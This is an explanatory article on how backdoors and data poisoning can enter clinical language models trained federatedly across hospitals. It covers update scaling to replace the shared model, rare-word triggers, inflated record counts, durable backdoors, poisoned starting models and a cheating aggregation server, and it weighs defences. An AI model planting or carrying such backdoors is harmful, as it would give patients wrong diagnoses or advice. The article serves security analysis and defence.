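# Backdoor Risk and Defences in Federated Training of Clinical Text Models

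## How hospitals train a shared text model, and what a backdoor in it is

Federated learning trains one model across several sites that keep their data and share only model updates, which are the changes each site makes to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It is useful to hospitals because a language model that reads clinical notes needs a great many notes to learn from, and privacy rules usually stop those notes from leaving the institution that wrote them. It also creates a security problem, because nobody sees all the training data. A participant who corrupts part of the training may teach the shared model a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the text contains a chosen word, phrase or other feature.

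*Training a Deep Contextualized Language Model for International Classification of Diseases* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) describes how three medical centres in Taiwan trained one model together without pooling their discharge notes. When a patient leaves hospital, coders read the discharge note and assign codes from the ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Hospitals need these codes for statistics and reimbursement, and the model was trained to propose them from the text. Far Eastern Memorial Hospital had 100,334 notes, National Taiwan University Hospital had 239,592 and Taipei Veterans General Hospital had 283,535. Each note carried between 1 and 20 codes, and 17,745 different codes occurred in the data.

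### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. *An in-depth evaluation of federated learning on biomedical natural language processing* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes four steps in each round. First, a coordinating server sends the current model to the hospitals. Each hospital then trains the model on its own records and sends its update back. Finally, the server combines the updates into a new shared model, which starts the next round. In the Taiwanese study, each hospital went through its own notes five times per round, and the server combined the updates 20 times.

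The usual rule for combining is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which weights each hospital by its number of records:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the shared parameters at the start of round $t$, $\Delta_k$ for the update from hospital $k$, $n_k$ for the number of records hospital $k$ trained on, and $K$ for the number of hospitals. Papers often write the rule as an average of the hospitals' complete parameter sets, which gives the same result because the averaging weights add up to one.

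The Taiwanese note counts give weights of about 0.161, 0.384 and 0.455. Averaging reduces each hospital's change without discarding it, so if training at Far Eastern Memorial raised a parameter by 0.10 and the other two hospitals left it alone, the shared parameter would rise by 0.016.

Under this scheme, the server receives a long list of numbers (about 859 MB per model in Taiwan) and never reads the notes. Those numbers can still reveal patient information. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of healthcare applications, cites work in which shared updates exposed large parts of the training data. Some projects therefore add secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates, or differential privacy, which limits how much one record or one hospital can change the result.

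### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

The Taiwanese hospitals started from PubMedBERT, a language model already trained on biomedical literature, and adjusted its parameters for the coding task. Engineers call this full fine-tuning when every parameter may change. Full fine-tuning is slow across institutions. Federated training took about a week, compared with two days at one hospital, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the size of the transfers and waiting for the slowest machine.

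Larger models make the burden much worse. Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, has about 8 billion parameters, and one copy takes up 29.92 GB. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids sending it. The method freezes each original weight matrix $W$, which has $d$ rows and $l$ columns, and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $l$ columns. The engineers choose the rank, $r$, to be far smaller than both $d$ and $l$.

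A full correction would contain $dl$ numbers, while the two thin matrices contain only $dr + rl$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank $r$ of 16, that means 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The hospitals exchange only $A$ and $B$, which together form the adapter.

Averaging adapters has a side effect that averaging whole models does not have. Suppose two hospitals of equal size send $(B_1, A_1)$ and $(B_2, A_2)$, and the server averages the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately. The merged correction is then

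$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(B_1A_1 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1 + B_2A_2\right),$$

whereas the average of the two hospitals' corrections would be $\tfrac{1}{2}(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2)$. The cross terms $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$ belong to neither hospital's own model. A hospital that has tested its own adapter has therefore not tested the merged one.

### How clinical text differs between hospitals

Clinical notes differ between hospitals. Peng and colleagues point to terms that vary between institutions and to record systems with different templates and coding schemes. The same abbreviation can also have different meanings, so "MS" may mean multiple sclerosis in a neurology note and mitral stenosis in a cardiology note. Specialty also determines which diagnoses appear in the notes. Hospitals may also write in different languages, and *Fed-XLM-R*, which describes a multilingual federated system for mental health triage,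 cites a review that found non-English clinical languages poorly covered in federated health systems. Technical papers call data with such site differences non-IID, because the hospitals' records do not look like random draws from one common pool.

The Taiwanese results below show the size of these differences in F1 scores, which combine the share of proposed codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

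| Training notes | Tested at Far Eastern Memorial | Tested at National Taiwan University | Tested at Taipei Veterans General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far Eastern Memorial only | 0.741 | 0.512 | 0.160 |
| National Taiwan University only | 0.558 | 0.771 | 0.159 |
| Taipei Veterans General only | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.569 |
| All three, federated | 0.710 | 0.614 | 0.554 |

A model trained at one hospital could be nearly useless at another. Chen and colleagues attribute this to differences in doctors, coders and diseases, and at Taipei Veterans General to a very different mix of codes. The federated model did better overall, with a weighted average of 0.614 against 0.535 for the best single-hospital model. But each hospital's own model scored higher than the federated one on that hospital's notes, and National Taiwan University Hospital's score would have dropped by 0.16 if it had switched. *Eleven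 quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) lists unexpected imbalances in accuracy as a drawback of federated learning, along with operational complexity and privacy risk.

### What federated training has achieved on biomedical text

The Taiwanese notes came from three separate institutions, but it is less clear whether a real network connected them during training. The paper places a training site in each hospital but also reports that the study ran on two computing nodes. Much of the other evidence comes from simulation.

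The 2024 evaluation by Peng and colleagues, the broad early benchmark, tested six language models with 20 million to 334 million parameters on two tasks, using eight corpora. Named entity recognition is finding mentions of things such as drugs or diseases, and relation extraction is deciding how two such mentions are connected. Only one source was hospital text, a set of discharge summaries that counts as two of the eight corpora because it served both tasks. The rest came from research literature. In most experiments, the researchers split a single corpus at random into ten parts and treated each part as a site.

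Under those conditions, federated training nearly matched pooled training. On entities in the discharge summaries, the general-purpose model BERT scored 0.828 when trained on one site's share, 0.877 with federated averaging and 0.879 with pooled data. An older, smaller network scored 0.729, 0.782 and 0.834. Very small sites gained little from federated training. On a corpus of gene and disease relations, with 28 training sentences per site, BERT scored 0.522 when trained on one site's share, 0.527 with federated training and 0.750 with pooled data.

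One experiment came closer to real site differences by treating two separately compiled collections of gene names as two sites. Federated averaging scored 0.934 and pooled training 0.964. The same model showed a smaller gap, between 0.879 and 0.884, on randomly split discharge summaries, so random splits leave out much of what makes the problem hard. FedProx, a variant that penalises a site for moving far from the shared model, raised the federated score to 0.944 at its mildest setting but lowered it to 0.880 at its strongest.

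A later study, *Federated Learning for ICD Classification with Lightweight Models and Pretrained Embeddings* (2025), made its sites even more alike. It divided one public American collection, MIMIC-IV, among 20 simulated hospitals and kept only codes with at least ten examples at each. The team used a public collection because legal and privacy constraints had kept their earlier work, a model trained on more than 300,000 emergency notes, to a single French hospital.

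Federated work has since moved to large language models. *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents two methods, Fed-MedLoRA and Fed-MedLoRA+, for extracting entities and relations from clinical notes. Fed-MedLoRA applies federated averaging to LoRA adapters. For Llama-3.1-8B the adapters hold about 42 million numbers, so the sites send 99.48% less data than with full fine-tuning. The whole two-site experiment sent 1.25 GB, where full fine-tuning would have sent 239 GB. Training used about 14 GB of graphics memory, which is available on one good consumer card.

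Fed-MedLoRA+ changes the weights in the average. The server keeps a small validation set of its own, five records in these experiments, and measures the loss $\ell_k$ (the size of the prediction error) of each hospital's model on it. A hospital's weight then becomes

$$C_k = \frac{n_k\, e^{-\ell_k}}{\sum_i n_i\, e^{-\ell_i}}.$$

The correction is small. If two hospitals have the same number of records and losses of 0.2 and 0.5, the one with the higher loss still gets 43% of the weight.

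The main experiments had two or three sites, each represented by a different dataset: intensive-care records (MIMIC-III), sample medical transcripts (MTSamples), and notes from UT Physicians, a practice in Texas. The differences between the sites were therefore real, but the hospitals did not run the training themselves, and the datasets were small, with 25, 96 and 65 training documents. The strict F1 scores below are for the MIMIC-III test notes in the two-site experiment with Llama-3.1-8B.

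| Training | Entities | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| None (model as released) | 0.345 | 0.203 |
| One site (average) | 0.803 | 0.648 |
| Fed-MedLoRA | 0.847 | 0.850 |
| Fed-MedLoRA+ | 0.850 | 0.860 |
| Pooled data | 0.856 | 0.867 |

Most of the benefit came from federated training itself, and the adaptive weights added a little. The gains carried over to a new institution, Yale New Haven Health, where the three-site Fed-MedLoRA+ model scored 0.730 at finding entities, compared with 0.397 for the untrained model and 0.733 for one trained on pooled data. The 291 sentences used there served only for testing and came from just four patients' records, so the result is weak evidence about the health system as a whole.

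When UT Physicians joined as a third site, the Fed-MedLoRA+ entity score on MIMIC-III notes fell from 0.850 to 0.803. In a test with up to ten sites and a smaller model, Li and colleagues found a loss of 3.9% on entities and 7.5% on relations compared with pooled training. The ten sites were random shards of the three datasets, so the test measures the effect of adding sites but not the effect of differences between hospitals.

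Li and colleagues assume that every hospital and the server follow the protocol faithfully, even if some are curious about the others' data. This assumption matters for security because their scores measure what cooperation can achieve among honest parties.

### What a backdoor looks like in test results

Suppose several hospitals have trained a shared model to list the diagnoses in a discharge note, and someone wants it to omit pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) whenever the note contains a certain phrase. The phrase is the trigger, and the learned behaviour of omitting the diagnosis when the phrase appears is the backdoor.

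Two measures describe how well such an attack has worked. Clean performance is the model's performance on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. The invented results below compare three models on 1,000 ordinary notes and on 200 notes that each record a pulmonary embolism and contain the trigger.

| Model | Correct on ordinary notes | Clean performance | Diagnosis omitted on triggered notes | Attack success rate |
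|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 912 of 1,000 | 91.2% | 18 of 200 | 9% |
| Poisoned to lower accuracy | 741 of 1,000 | 74.1% | 52 of 200 | 26% |
| Backdoored | 909 of 1,000 | 90.9% | 192 of 200 | 96% |

The model without the backdoor also sometimes omits the diagnosis by mistake. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the omission rate for a comparable model that has no backdoor. Here the trigger raises the omission rate from 9% to 96%.

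Ordinary validation, which tests a model on notes held back from training, produces only the clean performance column. The models with and without the backdoor differ there by three notes in 1,000. Chance moves such a score by about 0.9 percentage points between samples of that size, so nobody could tell the two models apart this way. A larger test set of the same kind would not help much. If the trigger occurs in one note in 10,000, a random set of 1,000 notes has less than a 10% chance of containing it, and one wrong answer would lower the score by only 0.1 percentage points. To measure the 96%, a tester must already have notes that contain the trigger.

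A server that weights hospitals by their results on ordinary notes, as Fed-MedLoRA+ does, also fails to detect backdoors. An update containing a backdoor would keep its full weight if it had a low loss on five clean records.

Poisoning means corrupting the training, either through the records or through the update itself, and a backdoor is one possible result. The second model in the table shows another result. The attacker has made it worse at everything, and the trigger has no special effect, since the model omits the diagnosis about as often as its general error rate would suggest. Damage on that scale shows up in routine validation, but smaller damage may not, because differences between honest sites can also reduce accuracy a great deal. In a study with no attacker, the federated model in Taiwan scored 0.16 below National Taiwan University Hospital's own model on that hospital's notes.

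## Who could plant a backdoor, and how much access that takes

A backdoor can enter a shared clinical model by four routes. A participating hospital may be dishonest, or an intruder may have taken over its training machine. Poisoned records may enter an honest hospital's data. Whoever runs the coordinating server may alter the model. The hospitals' starting model may already contain a backdoor. These routes differ in how much an attacker must control and who could notice.

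| Route | What the attacker controls | What others can observe | Safeguards that could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest or compromised hospital | Its records, its training process and the update it sends, in every round | The server sees the update unless secure aggregation hides it; other hospitals see only the combined model | Size limits and robust aggregation at the server; checks on who joins and what software they run |
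| Poisoned records in an honest hospital | Some of the records, but not the training or the update | The hospital can read the records; the server sees an update that honest software computed | Record screening and source tracking inside the hospital; a cap on how many records one source contributes |
| Dishonest coordinating server | The combining rule and the model each hospital receives | Hospitals see the model they receive, but not the other updates behind it | Independent recomputation of the combined model; hospitals' own tests of it |
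| Backdoored starting model | The parameters before the first round | Every hospital holds the file; later updates come from clean records | Checks on the supplier; tests of the model before training begins |

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, assume that a compromised participant, in this setting a hospital, can choose its training records, train however it likes, edit the resulting parameters before sending them, and change tactics from round to round. It cannot change how the participants' parameters are combined or how the other participants train. Malware on the hospital's training machine would have the same powers, so the hospital's management need not know about the attack.

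Someone who can only add or alter records has much less control over the update, because the hospital's own software produces it from those records. But far more people have this kind of access. In their 2026 threat analysis, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Journal of Medical Internet Research), Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues name documentation staff, data analysts and research coordinators among the insiders whose ordinary access would be enough. They also describe a hypothetical attack from outside, in which recruited people give scripted histories at real appointments and the clinic's transcription software writes these into the record. They say this scenario has no precedent and give it low confidence.

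Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume an honest server. This assumption matters in a hospital consortium because whoever runs the server can replace the shared model directly, without the change being averaged with other updates or filtered. At least one experiment on medical text has given the attacker control of the server. A second party could detect a crude substitution by recomputing the combined model from the individual updates, but secure aggregation hides those updates.

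### Why one update can dominate the average

Averaging shrinks every hospital's change, so an attacker can compensate by enlarging its own change before sending it. Suppose hospital $a$ has the weight $p_a = n_a/n$ and wants the shared parameters to become $w^{*}$, those of a backdoored model. If it sends

$$\Delta_a = \frac{w^{*} - w_t}{p_a},$$

then federated averaging produces

$$w_{t+1} = w^{*} + \sum_{k \neq a} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k.$$

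Dividing by $p_a$ cancels the averaging. Late in training the honest hospitals' updates tend to be small, so the shared model ends up close to $w^{*}$. With eight equally weighted hospitals, if one hospital sends a change of 0.10 in a parameter, it would normally move that parameter in the shared model by 0.0125. If it sends 0.80 instead, the shared parameter moves by the full 0.10.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested an attack they call model replacement on image classification and on a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts. One attacker taking part in one round brought the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction experiment with 80,000 participants, 8 attackers (0.01%) were enough to reach 50%. Attackers who could only poison their training data needed 400 participants (0.5%) to match that.

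The enlargement is also a weakness for the attacker, because a server can limit the size of the updates it accepts. Such a limit is less effective in a small consortium, where the attacker needs less enlargement. If all participants had equal weight, an attacker would have to multiply its change by 1,000 in a group of 1,000 but only by 8 in a group of eight hospitals. Taipei Veterans General Hospital, which had 45.5% of the weight in the Taiwanese study, would need a factor of only 2.2. Honest updates might well differ in size by that much when hospitals differ as strongly as those three did.

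### Why rare words make efficient triggers

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Training on a note adjusts the embeddings of the words in that note and leaves most of the others almost unchanged.

Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, chose trigger words that honest participants hardly ever write. Honest updates to such a word's embedding are close to zero, so they barely counteract the attacker's change. Averaging makes that change smaller but does not distort it. Performance on clean text stays intact because the trigger word rarely appears there.

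Their classification tests used general English: newsgroup posts on twenty subjects, and short texts labelled positive or negative. Of the 100 participants, 10 trained in each round. The final attack success rate was between 87% and 99% when attackers made up 1% of participants for the newsgroup posts and 0.5% for the short texts. On the short texts, which were the simpler task, having 0.1% of participants as attackers was enough for a success rate above 90%. Differences between participants did not protect the newsgroup model, where the attack success rate was 98.4% when the subjects were most unevenly spread among participants and 86.9% when they were most evenly spread.

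Clinical notes probably offer plenty of rare words, since hospitals have their own abbreviations and template headings. But a rare word only works as a trigger if someone puts it in a note once the model is in use. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe semantic backdoors, which avoid this step by reacting to features that occur naturally in the input. In a hospital, that could be a phrase that doctors already write. But honest participants' notes would contain the same phrase, and training on them would push the model back towards the right answer.

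LoRA may block the embedding attack in its original form. If the hospitals exchange only adapters and keep the embeddings frozen, a participant cannot send a changed embedding. The adapter can still carry a backdoor, but every hospital trains it in every round, so the attacker can no longer rely on honest updates being close to zero.

### How a backdoor outlasts the attacker

An attacker may leave partway through training, or the consortium may discover and expel it. Choe, Park and colleagues (2025), in *SDBA*, measured what happens to the backdoor afterwards. Their main test was next-word prediction on Reddit posts, with 8,000 participants, ten of whom trained in each round. They first trained the models on honest data until the models stopped improving. Then, for a fixed number of rounds, one of the ten participants was an attacker. After that, only honest participants trained.

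The SDBA attack on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, lasted 30 rounds. When the server used no defence, the attack's success rate stayed above 50% for 565 rounds. The published formula counts these rounds from the start of the attack, but the accompanying text counts them from its end, so the backdoor persisted for at least 535 rounds after the attacker stopped participating. SDBA confines the backdoor to selected layers. In an older type of network, it also avoids the parameters that training changes most, so that later honest updates overwrite less of the backdoor.

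The results for a simple attack, with no special measures for durability, are perhaps more worrying. Its backdoor stayed above 50% for 355 rounds in GPT-2, but in the older and smaller network it had faded below 3% after 36 rounds, even though the attacker had taken part for 100. Choe and colleagues suggest that honest updates do not easily overwrite the backdoor in the larger model because it has so many parameters.

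These round counts do not apply directly to hospitals. A Reddit user contributes a little text, whereas each Taiwanese hospital trained on all its notes five times per round, so one hospital round involves much more honest training. But the whole Taiwanese project took only 20 rounds, and a consortium that expels a hospital near the end of such a short project has little reason to expect the remaining rounds to remove a backdoor.

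### Backdoors that arrive with the starting model

The Taiwanese hospitals all started from PubMedBERT, and the Fed-MedLoRA experiments started from models such as Llama-3.1-8B. A backdoor in a starting model would reach every site before the first round, so the attacker would not need to take part in the federated training.

Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, tested a version of this on images and news articles. In their system, the server asks a large commercial model to write synthetic training examples. The server trains the starting model on these examples and uses them again in every round, when it combines the participants' models. The attacker inserts a malicious instruction into the server's request, so that some of the examples teach the backdoor. Every participant is honest and trains on clean data.

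On the news articles, with ten participants, the attack succeeded on 71% to 79% of triggered inputs, while clean performance was between 89% and 96%. Defences that look for unusual updates had little effect because the updates came from clean data. In the test where participants had similar data and the same type of model, limiting update size lowered the attack success rate from 76% to 71%. Krum, a rule that selects the update that appears most trustworthy, lowered it to 75%. Differential privacy lowered it to 40% but also reduced clean performance by 11.5 percentage points.

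This result is weaker evidence about backdoored starting models than it first appears, because the attack also used poisoned examples in every round. Li, Wu and Wang separated the two effects in a further test on images. When they poisoned only the starting model, later training on clean examples removed most of the backdoor, at least in this test. The attack success rate fell to about 10% by the end of training, against about 2% for a system under no attack. When they poisoned only the examples used in later rounds, the success rate took 40 rounds to pass 80%.

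It is uncertain whether fine-tuning would remove a backdoor from a hospital's language model. The durability results for GPT-2 suggest that the backdoor would survive, and full fine-tuning and LoRA may behave differently. LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, so any backdoor in them remains, and the adapter would have to learn to counteract it. Training on clean notes without the trigger does little to teach the adapter this. Abtahi and colleagues consider a scenario in which a commercial medical model is poisoned, and suppose that it could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once. They give this scenario medium confidence, which on their scale means that it rests on similar studies in related fields.

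### The arithmetic of a small consortium

If eight hospitals have equal weight, each holds 12.5% of the total, and two that collude hold 25%. In the experiments with many participants, attackers made up between 0.01% and 1% of them, so a single dishonest hospital's share of participants is 12.5 to 1,250 times as large.

The gap is smaller than it looks for Yoo and Kwak's results. A group of 100 cannot include a fraction of an attacker, so they set the lower shares by varying how often an attacker took part. A share of 1% meant one appearance every ten rounds on average. In those rounds, the attacker was one of ten participants and had about a tenth of the influence. A hospital in a consortium of eight has slightly more influence than that, and has it in every round.

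Li, Wu and Wang made a more direct comparison in their image experiments. Besides their own method, they tested a conventional attack in which a malicious participant enlarged its update. With 100 participants, ten of whom trained in each round, the attack succeeded on 4% of triggered images, no more than without an attack. With ten participants who all trained in every round, it succeeded on 41%. The test does not isolate the effect of a participant's weight, because dividing the same images among ten sites also gave each site more data, and poisoned examples at the server helped the attack. Still, the result suggests that an attack's failure among many participants is poor evidence that a small consortium is safe.

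Federated averaging weights each hospital's update by its number of records. If the server accepts whatever count a hospital reports, a dishonest hospital can gain influence by claiming more records than it has. For example, if eight hospitals have 10,000 records each, one that claims 70,000 raises its weight from 12.5% to 50%. The server can remove this advantage by checking the counts or capping each hospital's weight, without inspecting the updates.

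### Number or share of poisoned records

An attacker who can only insert records may not need many. Abtahi and colleagues conclude from 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025 that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough whatever the size of the dataset, with attack success rates typically of 60% or more. They therefore reject the view that a larger collection of clean data dilutes the poison.

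The strongest evidence for that claim comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. It worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size and failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

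Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what hospitals do. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. One plausible explanation is that clean examples do not contain the trigger, so they do little to weaken what the model learns from the poisoned ones.

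The review by Abtahi and colleagues adds less independent support than its count of 41 studies suggests, because it cites Souly and colleagues for the claim about absolute numbers. It also prioritised studies that reported reproducible attacks, so its success rates cannot show how often an attempt would fail. For federated fine-tuning of language models, it gives a figure of 250 poisoned samples at one malicious participant with 10,000 samples. Its source is *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan and colleagues, 2023), which Souly and colleagues describe as an attack on the tuning of a single model. The figure needs to be traced further before it is used to set a safety limit.

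In federated training, the number and the share of poisoned records probably both matter. The number affects whether the hospital's own model learns the backdoor, and the hospital's weight in the average then determines how much of that change reaches the shared model. Suppose 250 poisoned notes are enough to plant a backdoor in one hospital's model. Averaging keeps 12.5% of the change in a consortium of eight equal hospitals and 2% in a consortium of fifty. The hospital then trains on the same notes in the next round and pushes the shared model in the same direction again. Under the Taiwanese schedule of five passes in each of 20 rounds, it would use every poisoned note 100 times. Souly and colleagues trained each model in one place, so their results cannot show how far this repetition makes up for averaging.

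Percentages are a poor guide for anyone checking records. Taipei Veterans General has 283,535 notes, so 250 poisoned ones would be 0.09% of them. A rule that tolerated suspicious notes up to 1% of the total would let through more than 2,800. The best place to look is inside the hospital. In an example from Abtahi and colleagues, 250 poisoned samples make up 0.025% of the data from 50 institutions, but 1.2% of the data at the one institution that holds them all, alongside 20,000 legitimate samples.

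The figure of 250 poisoned documents is not a safe threshold. It comes from tests of one kind of behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents. It also does not cover very small datasets. The Fed-MedLoRA sites had between 25 and 96 training documents, so a single poisoned document would have been 1% to 4% of a site's data.

### How realistic such attacks are

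In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that deployed federated systems are much harder to poison than the attack literature suggests. Researchers often assume that an attacker controls a quarter of the participants, which would mean 250 million phones for a keyboard app with about a billion installations. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% of participants a realistic upper limit for attackers who poison data and 0.01% for attackers who manipulate updates. At those shares, plain averaging still produced working models, although some lost accuracy. On one image dataset, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% under data poisoning and to 73.4% under manipulated updates. With simple defences such as a limit on update size, the loss usually stayed below 1% even when attackers made up 1% of participants.

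They also consider groups of up to 100 organisations, and give hospitals as an example. They report that data poisoning was completely ineffective in these groups, even with plain averaging. They think manipulated updates are unlikely there because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

Much of this does not apply to backdoors in a small consortium. Shejwalkar and colleagues chose to study attacks that try to lower accuracy for everyone. Someone planting a backdoor wants accuracy to stay the same, so an attack that leaves the model accurate may have succeeded. The cost argument also depends on having many participants. Compromising 0.1% of a billion phones means breaking into a million devices, but in a consortium of eight hospitals, compromising one is enough to reach 12.5%. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that anyone who can control more than a tenth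 of a phone app's users could probably control the server too, but compromising one hospital does not give access to the server.

The argument from contracts and maintained software is reasonable, but it rests on judgement rather than measurement and addresses only one of the four routes. A contract gives a hospital good reason to behave honestly, but it does not protect against an intruder with stolen credentials, an employee who alters records, or a starting model poisoned before the consortium existed.

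Other parts of the case do apply to hospitals. The members know each other, so an attacker cannot join under many false identities, and a site can inspect its own data and remove a suspiciously large batch. Shejwalkar and colleagues also note that people with the skill and access to manipulate updates could instead steal login details or demand a ransom. A hospital intruder who wants money would probably do the same, since a backdoor works slowly and may fail. A backdoor makes more sense for someone who wants a specific, hidden effect. Abtahi and colleagues list harm to particular groups of patients, sabotage of a competitor and financial gain as possible aims.

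Both sides rely on judgement to estimate how often anyone will try to plant a backdoor. Abtahi and colleagues describe their eight scenarios as projections, not documented incidents. They also rely on expert opinion for their estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months, and longer in federated systems.

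## What attacks on medical text models have shown

Researchers have planted backdoors in models that read clinical notes and in a federated model that answers medical questions. But the attacks on clinical notes all took place at a single site, and the federated attack used public question sets and simulated participants, so each experiment covers only part of what a hospital consortium would face.

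### Mortality prediction from intensive-care notes

In *BadCLM*, Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024) attacked models that read intensive-care notes and predict whether the patient will die in hospital. The notes came from MIMIC-III, the public collection also used as a site in the Fed-MedLoRA experiments. The team used 14,068 hospital visits for training and 3,107 for testing. All four models were variants of BERT, and three had already been trained on biomedical or clinical text.

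The attacker inserts a trigger into some training notes and changes their labels. The attacker also alters the training procedure so that some attention heads, which relate the words in a text to one another, concentrate on the trigger. A dishonest hospital could alter the training procedure, but someone who can only add records could not.

| Model | AUC on ordinary notes, no backdoor | AUC on ordinary notes, with backdoor | Attack success rate |
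|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.77 | 0.76 | 88% |
| BioRoberta | 0.83 | 0.86 | 91% |
| BioBERT | 0.76 | 0.75 | 90% |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.79 | 0.79 | 91% |

AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The backdoor lowered the AUC by at most 0.01, and BioRoberta scored higher with the backdoor than without it, so nobody could have identified the backdoored models from these scores.

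The attack success rates are harder to interpret, because Lyu and colleagues do not report the same rate for a model without the backdoor. Only 359 of the 3,107 test visits ended in death, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right 88.4% of the time. In a further test on ClinicalBERT, the trigger was meant to make the model predict survival for patients who died, and it succeeded 90.3% of the time. But the model's accuracy on ordinary notes was 89.5%, barely better than predicting survival for everyone. The model may therefore miss many deaths even without the trigger.

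The reverse attack, in which the trigger made the model predict death for patients who survived, gives better evidence that the trigger worked. Its success rate was again 90.3%, and the model's accuracy on ordinary notes was 89.1%. At that accuracy, the model can have wrongly predicted death for at most about 12% of survivors without the trigger, so ordinary errors cannot explain the success rate.

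Lyu and colleagues did not test a defence. They also did not average the backdoored model with clean ones, so their results do not measure how much of the backdoor would survive federated averaging. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents the same study again, so it does not count as a second experiment.

### Wrong answers without a hidden trigger

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) tried to make BioGPT, a text generator trained on biomedical literature, give wrong advice about breast cancer. They attacked both the released model and a version fine-tuned on 65,000 de-identified notes from the Mayo Clinic. With advice from oncologists, they wrote 44 test questions about treatment and side effects. For each question, they chose wrong terms, such as an unsuitable drug, and counted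 how often these appeared in the answers.

Das and colleagues call such a term a trigger word, although it appears in the model's answer rather than the question. By the usual definition, the attack is poisoning without a trigger, so a doctor or a tester could get the wrong answer by asking an ordinary question.

The two attacks require different levels of access. In the first, the attacker only contributes training examples, in which a commercial language model has inserted the wrong term into a fluent answer. In the second, the attacker has access to the model's parameters and directly edits an association, such as the link between a symptom and its usual drug. After training on poisoned examples, one model recommended treating diarrhoea with mesna, which protects the bladder during chemotherapy, instead of loperamide, the correct answer.

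The poisoned examples made the wrong terms much more frequent, but Das and colleagues show the rates only in a chart, without numbers. Their scores only partly support their conclusion that standard text scores can hardly distinguish a poisoned model from a clean one. For the model fine-tuned on Mayo Clinic notes, fluency did not suffer, but overlap with the reference answers fell from 1.00 for the clean model to 0.73 after training on poisoned examples and to 0.31 after editing. A perfect score is surprising for free text. Every test question had a wrong term assigned to it, so the scores do not measure whether the model still answered other questions normally.

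*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes inserting false biomedical facts by directly editing 1.1% of a model's weights. The method was tested on 1,025 such facts, and the model's performance on other biomedical tasks held up. Anyone who holds the shared model, including the coordinating server, could attempt such an edit without access to the hospitals' records.

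False content can also enter the training data before a hospital obtains its starting model. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion or 4 billion parameters from scratch on The Pile, a large public text collection, after mixing in false medical articles. An attacker could do this without access to the training, by publishing text that a later collection will include. A commercial language model wrote 50,000 false medical articles for less than $100. Alber and colleagues consider web crawls and open forums exposed to this kind of poisoning, and PubMed much less so.

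This attack has no trigger, so it has no attack success rate in the usual sense. The researchers instead read hundreds of generated passages and judged whether they could cause harm. AHRQ PSNet (2025), a US government site on patient safety, summarises the result as showing that even a small amount of misinformation in the training text can produce a harmful model. The smaller models' training text contained 31.4 billion tokens (words or word fragments), so a poisoned share of 0.5% was about 157 million tokens.

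Alber and colleagues also tested a defence that checks the model's answers. A language model extracts each medical claim from an answer as two concepts and the relation between them. A program then looks for the claim in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 relations among 21,706 concepts, and treats a claim without a match as potentially harmful. The defence depends on how complete the database is. When the researchers instead used the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical vocabularies, it covered only about 11% of the true statements.

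Such a check is suited to false statements of fact. It would not detect a diagnosis omitted from a list, because the answer would contain no false claim to look up. The same problem arises in mortality prediction, where the output is only a risk estimate.

### A coordinating server that plants an advertisement

*When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) combines medical text with federated training. The attacker runs the coordinating server, which follows the protocol during training and never sees a record, but stores the updates and alters the final model before releasing it. When a user asks a medical question and also requests a clinic, the altered model answers the question and recommends one particular clinic. The attacker waits until training ends because honest updates would probably weaken a backdoor planted earlier.

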